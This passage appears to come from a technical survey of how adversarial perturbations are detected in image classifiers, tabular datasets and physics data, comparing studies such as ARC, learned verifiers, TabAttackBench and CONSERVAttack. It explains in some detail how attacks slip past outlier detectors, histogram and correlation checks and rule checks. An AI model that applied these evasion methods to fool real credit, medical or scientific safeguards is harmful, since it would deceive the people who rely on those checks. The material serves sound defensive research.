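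Zhou and Patel (2022), in *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks*, looked for traces of an attack in the network's behaviour instead of the pixels. They propose that a network responds more linearly near an image that has already been attacked. Their detector takes six small sign steps from the input image. It computes the gradients of the class scores at the input and after each step, then measures how closely their directions agree. Agreement should be higher if the steps continue an earlier attack than if they start a new one. The detector summarises the agreement in two numbers, called the adversarial response characteristics (ARC), and a small classifier decides whether they look normal.

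Zhou and Patel trained each classifier on just 50 clean images and attacked versions of them made with the basic iterative method (BIM), also called iterative FGSM. The table gives the percentage of attacked images detected when the detector was not given the perturbation budget, which ranged from 2/255 to 16/255 for the L∞ attacks.

| Images | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-152, ImageNet | Swin Transformer, ImageNet |
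|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 3.4 | 18.6 | 27.1 |
| BIM | 30.9 | 30.6 | 49.1 |
| BIM under an L2 budget | 49.9 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| C&W | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Clean images wrongly flagged | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The single-step attack was harder to detect on all three networks, the reverse of the results for pixel statistics. On CIFAR-10 the detector flagged FGSM images only about twice as often as clean ones. Zhou and Patel explain that one step does not search the perturbation budget thoroughly enough to reach a region where the network is very linear. The test also favours BIM, since both the training examples and the added steps use it. The gap might be smaller with a classifier trained on FGSM.

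On ImageNet the trace almost disappeared when BIM had an L2 budget, and Zhou and Patel suggest that the two kinds of budget lead the search to different perturbations. Even for ordinary BIM, the detector works only on large perturbations. When the budget was known, it detected 79 to 98% of attacked images at 16/255 but at most 4% at 2/255. It also seems unsuitable for adversarially trained networks, which respond so linearly to clean images that clean and attacked images are hard to separate.

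Zhou and Patel did not test an informed attack. They argue that one would be impractical because it would need at least seven matrices of second derivatives, each taking up 84.4 GiB for an ImageNet photograph. This may overstate the difficulty, since programs can often use curvature without storing such a matrix, as SORA does when it sets its step size.

### Tests against informed attackers in 2026

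Recent detection studies more often test against attackers who know the detector. *GraphRectify* (2026), which adapts a detector from one network to another, uses four such attacks, including FGSM with a single step of 8/255 and PGD with 20 steps. *USAD* (2026) compares whole sets of images with clean data, and its tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet include an attacker with full access to the classifier and the detector.

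In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) detect adversarial images using a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. Their detector compares the image with many general descriptions and looks for an unusual pattern of matches. They report strong detection when they trained and tested on the same attack, and weaker but still substantial detection of attacks not used in training. They also examined attacks aimed at the detector.

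*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, November 2026), by the same researchers, has some of the clearest figures on informed attacks. They trained a second network, the verifier, on adversarial images designed to fool both it and the classifier. The system rejects an image if the verifier gives too low a probability to the classifier's answer. They set the threshold to reject about 5% of clean images.

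They then attacked this system and four older kinds of detector, targeting each detector's own score. The table gives the percentage of successful adversarial images that each detector accepted under 80-step PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 57.2 | 56.9 | 51.3 |
| Classifier's confidence | 99.4 | 97.2 | 99.9 |
| Energy, a score from all the class outputs | 99.3 | 97.0 | 99.9 |
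| Mahalanobis distance, ignoring correlations | 100.0 | 97.0 | 99.7 |
| Logistic regression on activations | 98.0 | 98.6 | 100.0 |

The verifier is a large improvement, but it still accepted more than half of the adversarial images. The improvement came from training against informed attacks. In a CIFAR-10 test, removing that training raised the share of adversarial images accepted from 53.8% to 99.8%.

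Protection against attacks bounded in one norm did not reliably extend to attacks bounded in another. Under a C&W-style attack with an L2 budget of 3.0, the verifier accepted 95.6% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on SVHN, but only 37.6% on STL-10. Perturbation length may explain the lower rate on STL-10. An L2 budget of 3.0 is 1.7 times the length of a full 8/255 sign step for the 32 × 32 images in CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but only 0.57 times the length of such a step at STL-10's original size of 96 × 96 pixels.

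## Detecting perturbations in tabular and physics data

Slightly changing every pixel can leave a photograph looking the same, but changes to a row in a table are easier to notice because people can read each entry separately. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* by running FGSM on a picture of a sleeping koala, which looks unchanged, and on a diabetes patient's record, where the changed numbers are easy to spot.

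People are still poor detectors. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, point out that only an expert can judge whether a record is plausible, and that an expert would look at just a few of its features. Programs therefore do most of the checking, in four ways:

- Rules state what a row may contain. An age can't be 200, a number of children must be whole, and an age group must match the age.
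- Histograms compare one feature's distribution in a new batch of rows with its usual distribution.
- Correlation matrices make the same comparison for each pair of features.
- Outlier detectors score how unusual a single row is, taking its features together.

Histograms and correlation matrices are computed over a batch of rows, so they cannot show which row an attacker changed, and a few altered rows in a large batch barely affect them.

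### Four measures of a changed row

He et al. propose four measures of a perturbation, all of which should be low if it is to go unnoticed. Proximity is the perturbation's Euclidean length or its largest change to one feature. Sparsity is the number of features that change. Deviation is the perturbation's Mahalanobis length. Sensitivity divides the change in each numerical feature by that feature's standard deviation and adds up the results, so it is high when an attack changes features that normally vary little.

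For a sign step without clipping or zero gradients, three of these measures depend only on the budget ε and the data, while the deviation also depends on the gradient's signs. With d numerical features, the length is ε√d, the sparsity is d, and the sensitivity is ε(1/σ₁ + … + 1/σ_d).

The 2024 study used five datasets with 569 to about 32,600 rows: Adult (census incomes), German credit, COMPAS (risk of reoffending), Diabetes and Breast Cancer. The targets were logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a small neural network. FGSM and PGD had an L∞ budget of 0.3, while C&W and DeepFool search for perturbations with small Euclidean length. DeepFool repeatedly treats the class boundary as flat and moves the input just across it. The table gives results for the neural network, with accuracy and success in per cent.

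| Dataset | Accuracy before attack | FGSM success | PGD success | DeepFool success | C&W success | FGSM length | C&W length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85.2 | 84.7 | 85.2 | 84.5 | 45.2 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| German credit | 79.0 | 76.6 | 78.7 | 80.7 | 62.0 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| COMPAS | 81.1 | 80.8 | 80.9 | 80.5 | 72.1 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Diabetes | 75.3 | 72.7 | 72.7 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
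| Breast Cancer | 97.4 | 96.9 | 96.9 | 96.9 | 82.8 | 1.42 | 0.28 |

Taking more steps raised the success rate by at most two percentage points. On the two linear classifiers, FGSM and PGD had identical success rates on every dataset. This is expected because the signs of a linear classifier's gradient are the same everywhere, so repeated sign steps add up to a single step.

The success rates are also close to the accuracies. An attack that starts from the model's own predictions and flips all of them would produce this pattern, because in a two-class problem flipping a wrong prediction corrects it. FGSM at this budget therefore probably flipped nearly every prediction, which left PGD no room to do better. On Diabetes, C&W was almost as successful with perturbations about a quarter as long.

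#### A problem with the deviation figures

He and colleagues conclude that FGSM and PGD deviate most from the data. Their figures don't support this for the neural network, where DeepFool has the highest deviation of these four attacks on every dataset except Diabetes.

The figures are also too small to be Mahalanobis lengths. A Mahalanobis length is at least as large as the change in any single feature, measured in standard deviations. For FGSM against logistic regression on Adult, the sensitivity was 2.49. Even if that is a sum over the four numerical features, at least one of them moved by an average of 0.62 standard deviations or more, so the average Mahalanobis length should be at least 0.62, but the printed deviation is 0.079.

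The likely cause is a calculation that used the covariance matrix Σ instead of its inverse. On Diabetes, the sensitivity of 1.69 seems to be an average per feature, which implies a typical standard deviation of 0.3/1.69 = 0.18. Multiplying this by the step's length of 0.78 gives about 0.14, which matches the printed deviation of 0.138. A measure built on Σ is high when a perturbation follows the directions in which the data vary most, so these figures can't show which attack is easiest to detect.

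The sensitivities don't have this problem. On the Diabetes dataset, FGSM moved the average feature by about 1.7 standard deviations when attacking logistic regression, while C&W moved it by 0.3.

#### Categories and rules

In the 2024 study by He and colleagues, FGSM, PGD and C&W never changed anyone's race, sex or marital status, while DeepFool changed race in 648 of 6,513 Adult records when it attacked the neural network. The study cautions that the other three attacks don't deliberately protect these features. The encoding explains why the features didn't change. A feature with three categories becomes three columns, and a person in the second category has the values (0, 1, 0). A sign step of 0.3 can at most turn these into (0.3, 0.7, 0.3), where the second value is still the largest. Changing the category takes a budget of at least 0.5.

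This restraint can make an attack detectable. In one COMPAS record, DeepFool lowered the age from 80 to 18 but left the age group at "Greater than 45". A sign step with a budget below 0.5 can cause the same mismatch, because it changes the age but can't change the age group. Simple range rules can also detect attacks. To make a Diabetes record look diabetic, LowProFool raised the patient's body mass index from 29.7 to 67.1, which He and colleagues call unrealistic.

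### Outlier rates on eleven datasets

He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, extended the comparison to 11 datasets ranging from 569 to a million rows. They attacked logistic regression, a neural network and two transformers designed for tables. They scaled all numerical features to between 0 and 1 and used budgets from 0.01 to 1. On an age column covering 20 to 80 years, a budget of 0.3 allows a change of up to 18 years.

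FGSM was often as successful as the multi-step attacks BIM and PGD. On four datasets, the three attacks had nearly identical success rates at every perturbation budget. BIM sometimes succeeded less often as the budget grew. On the MiniBooNE physics data, its success rate against one transformer fell from 100% to about 40%. The decline disappeared when BIM took more, smaller steps, so the step size had caused it. Step size also explains why FGSM beat PGD on phishing data.

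The benchmark measures deviation by the outlier rate, the share of attacked rows whose Mahalanobis distance exceeds a threshold. These rates can't contain the error of 2024, because distances that small would never exceed the threshold. The table gives the range across the four models, in per cent.

| Dataset | FGSM, BIM and PGD | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | about 100 | 20–46 | 14–34 |
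| COMPAS | 100 | 22–51 | 6–9 |
| Electricity | 60–88 | 12–39 | 2–9 |
| House prices | about 100 | 38–74 | 36–65 |
| Software defects | 100 | 52–83 | 16–78 |

On the Higgs data, with one of the transformers as the target, 100% of FGSM rows were outliers, compared with 67% for PGD and 63% for BIM, which are multi-step attacks given the same budget. This is probably because only FGSM uses the whole budget on every feature, as Corbino suggested for images.

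Other comparisons are less reliable because the budgets differ. He and colleagues state that they used ε = 0.3 for all three sign-based attacks. On the phoneme data, which have five features, that budget limits a perturbation's length to 0.3 × √5 = 0.67, but the reported length for FGSM reaches 1.05. The lengths fit a separate table of budgets chosen for each attack, model and dataset, which run from 0.07 to 1 for FGSM. For example, BIM's outlier rate against one transformer on the phoneme data was only 11%, but its budget was 0.3 and FGSM's was 1.

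The definition of an outlier is also unclear, because the text describes the altered row's distance from the centre of the data, while the formula uses its distance from the original row. For 28 features, a 95% threshold is a squared distance of 41.3. Ordinary rows have an average squared distance of 28 from the centre, so a perturbation with a Mahalanobis length of about 3.7 would bring a row at that distance to the threshold. Measured from the original row, the perturbation would need a length of 6.4. A real detector could only use the distance from the centre, since it has no access to the original row.

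The benchmark also combines the four measures into one score using a harmonic mean, and ranks DeepFool as the best balance of success and concealment. Lower values are better here, and a harmonic mean depends mostly on its smallest values, so an attack can get a good overall score by doing well on only one measure. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05 have a harmonic mean of 0.17.

### Detectors trained on ordinary rows

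Itzhakev and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University tested two detectors trained on unaltered rows. An isolation forest splits the data at random and flags rows that end up alone after few splits. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs each row, flags rows it reconstructs badly.

They trained a separate detector for each class and compared an attacked record with the class that the target model assigned to it. For example, a bad loan applicant's record that was altered to look like a good applicant's may seem unusual among good applicants, even if it would still seem ordinary among bad ones.

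The targets were tree-based models, which have no useful input gradient. Two attacks queried the model repeatedly, and five others computed iterative perturbations on a neural network and transferred them. The study therefore shows what such detectors can find, but not how often they would catch a single sign step. False alarms stayed below 4% on all three datasets:

- On 4,971 Twitter accounts labelled hateful or not, the autoencoder flagged 100% of the rows from most transfer attacks, while the isolation forest flagged none of them.
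- On intensive-care records, the autoencoder caught 60 to 90% of the rows from two of the transfer attacks and far fewer from the others.
- On video-transmission data, it caught 85 to 100% of rows, except that it missed every row that one query attack had pushed into the high-resolution class.

The Twitter result is the most informative because it shows that changing few features does not guarantee concealment. The transfer attacks changed only about 7 of the 115 features, yet the autoencoder still detected nearly all the attacks. An isolation forest splits on one feature at a time, so it is better at finding extreme values than unusual combinations of ordinary values.

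Itzhakev and colleagues also built an attack that restores some of the relationships between features that its changes break. For each feature that depends on others, they trained a regression model to predict its value from the rest of the row. After each change, the attack replaces the feature's value with that prediction.

### Perturbations in a learned latent space

An attacker can also try to learn what realistic rows look like. In *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, He, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained a variational autoencoder, which converts each row into a short list of numbers (its latent code) and back. Their attack adjusts the code over up to 300 steps, with a penalty on the size of the adjustment, until the decoded row fools the classifier.

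They compared it with FGSM at ε = 0.5. The paper describes this as half of each feature's range, but the numerical features were standardised, so 0.5 is half a standard deviation. The table gives percentages for a neural network.

| Dataset | FGSM success | FGSM outliers | Latent attack success | Latent attack outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 95.8 | 78.2 | 51.0 | 16.5 |
| Phishing | 94.6 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 17.8 |
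| Covertype (forest types) | 92.4 | 100.0 | 88.7 | 36.1 |
| German credit | 98.7 | 78.0 | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| Electricity | 59.6 | 0.0 | 80.2 | 3.0 |
| Pendigits (pen strokes) | 77.0 | 0.0 | 90.8 | 5.5 |

Rows perturbed with FGSM fell outside the data distribution on four datasets and inside it on two. The latent attack's rate did not exceed 36.1% for any model. The attack almost always failed on German credit, where 1,000 rows were too few to train the autoencoder well. Even without an attack, the autoencoder got about a quarter of that dataset's categorical values wrong.

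The test favours the latent attack because it measures outliers in the same latent space where the attack is designed to keep its perturbations small. Working in that space does not prevent outliers by itself, since PGD with a budget of 0.5 per latent coordinate produced 79.4% outliers on Adult and 77.4% on Phishing. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from penalising the length of the perturbation.

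Detection rates on the Electricity dataset depended heavily on the detector. The benchmark flagged 60 to 88% of the rows from sign-based attacks, while the latent-space detector flagged none of the FGSM rows. The rule printed in the latent-space study is also more lenient, because it compares an unsquared distance with a threshold meant for squared distances. If the software used the same rule, all the study's outlier rates are too low.

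### Keeping the histograms and breaking the correlations

Particle physicists check simulations against recorded data by comparing histograms and correlation matrices. *Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations* (Flek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents a gradient-free attack whose changes show up in the correlation matrix but not in the histograms. For each event, the attack replaces the values of some features with random draws from those features' own histograms. It stops when the classifier's prediction changes or after 100 tries.

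The Jensen–Shannon distance measures how much a histogram changes. For an original histogram p, a new one q and their average m, it is

D = √(½KL(p, m) + ½KL(q, m)),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is 0 for identical histograms and at most 0.83 with natural logarithms. On two physics classifiers, with 8 and 87 features, the average distance was about 0.01. LowProFool's distances were usually between twice and ten times as large.

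The attack draws values from the histograms but keeps only the draws that fool the classifier. Values that help fool it become more common, so the histograms change slightly.

The attack changes the correlations much more, and they vanish when it redraws every feature. For two features with a correlation of 0.9, the average change over the four entries of their correlation matrix is then 0.45.

Flek and colleagues report high fooling ratios (the share of correctly classified events that the attack turns into errors), which rise with the number of redrawn features. We can learn little about the classifier from the ratios at the upper end of that range, because an event with every feature redrawn has no connection to the original, and the original label no longer applies to it. If each redraw had a 5% chance of landing in the other class, an attack with 100 tries would succeed 99.4% of the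 time.

### Keeping both

Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026), in *Shapes are not enough*, closed the gap with CONSERVAttack, which limits changes to histograms and correlations together. It measures the change in the correlation matrix C by

Δ_F = ‖C_adv − C_clean‖_F / ‖C_clean‖_F,

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, redrawing both features gives Δ_F = 0.67.

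Like FGSM, the attack uses only the signs of each event's gradient. It then:

1. lists many possible step sizes for each feature, in the direction given by the sign;
2. calculates how each one would change the histograms and correlations of the whole dataset;
3. picks the step with the lowest weighted sum of D and Δ_F, or skips the feature if every step breaks a limit;
4. repeats this for ten rounds, leaving alone the events that already fool the classifier.

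For a classifier that separates Higgs boson events from background using 30 features, the limits were 0.006 for D and 0.0002 for Δ_F. For a jet classifier with 87 features, both were 0.003. Over ten runs on the Higgs task, the attack changed an average of 89% of the classifier's answers, and the average Jensen–Shannon distance stayed below 0.02 in all but one run. Since this is above the 0.006 limit on D, that limit probably applies to each update rather than to the total.

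Individual events can change a lot under these limits. If one event's value goes from 1 to 5 and another's from 5 to 1, the histogram stays the same. Correlation matrices measure only linear relations between pairs of features, so the attack can also disturb nonlinear relations, or relations among three features, without changing the matrix.

Bechtle and colleagues use CONSERVAttack to estimate how far undetected simulation errors could mislead a classifier. They also trained a second network to recognise the altered events and report that it makes the classifier less vulnerable, so the altered events must differ from real ones in ways the standard checks miss. CONSERVAttack is iterative and searches for perturbations that evade those checks, so its 89% figure shows how much the checks can miss but does not measure what a single sign step would achieve.

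### Which checks catch a sign step

Whether an outlier detector catches a sign step depends on the size of the step and the number of features. If a row has d independent, normally distributed features and the step moves each one by s standard deviations, the row's squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre averages d before the attack and d(1 + s²) after it. The feature counts and step sizes in the table come from the studies above and from the 184-feature jet tagger.

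| Features | Step in standard deviations | Average before | Average after | 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (Diabetes) | 1.7 | 8 | 31.1 | 15.5 |
| 8 (Electricity) | 0.5 | 8 | 10 | 15.5 |
| 16 (Pendigits) | 0.5 | 16 | 20 | 26.3 |
| 86 (Phishing) | 0.5 | 86 | 107.5 | 108.7 |
| 184 (jets) | 0.05 | 184 | 184.5 | 217 |

The detector easily detects the step on Diabetes but misses the one on jets. The middle rows fit the latent-space results, where none of the FGSM examples were outliers on Electricity or Pendigits but all of them were on Phishing, although that detector worked on latent codes. Correlated features make detection easier if the step moves them against their correlation. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, this made the squared Mahalanobis length of the sign step ten times as large as for uncorrelated features.

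Histograms also miss small steps. Shifting a normally distributed feature by 0.05 standard deviations in every row gives a Jensen–Shannon distance of about 0.018, which is within the range CONSERVAttack reached by careful searching. A shift of 1.7 standard deviations would be obvious.

A correlation matrix can fail to reveal an FGSM perturbation of any size. Against a linear classifier, FGSM adds the same vector to every row of a class. Adding a constant to a feature doesn't change its correlation with other features, so the matrix for that class stays the same if the attack doesn't clip any values. An outlier detector can still detect the shift in each row. With a non-linear classifier, the gradient signs vary from row to row, and the correlations do change.

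Checking data against exact rules can reveal even a tiny sign step. A shift of 0.01 changes a count of two children to 2.01, and it breaks the fixed relation between the two dot products in CMS's jet data. The attacker can avoid detection by rounding whole-number features and recalculating any feature that follows from others, but only for the rules the attacker knows.
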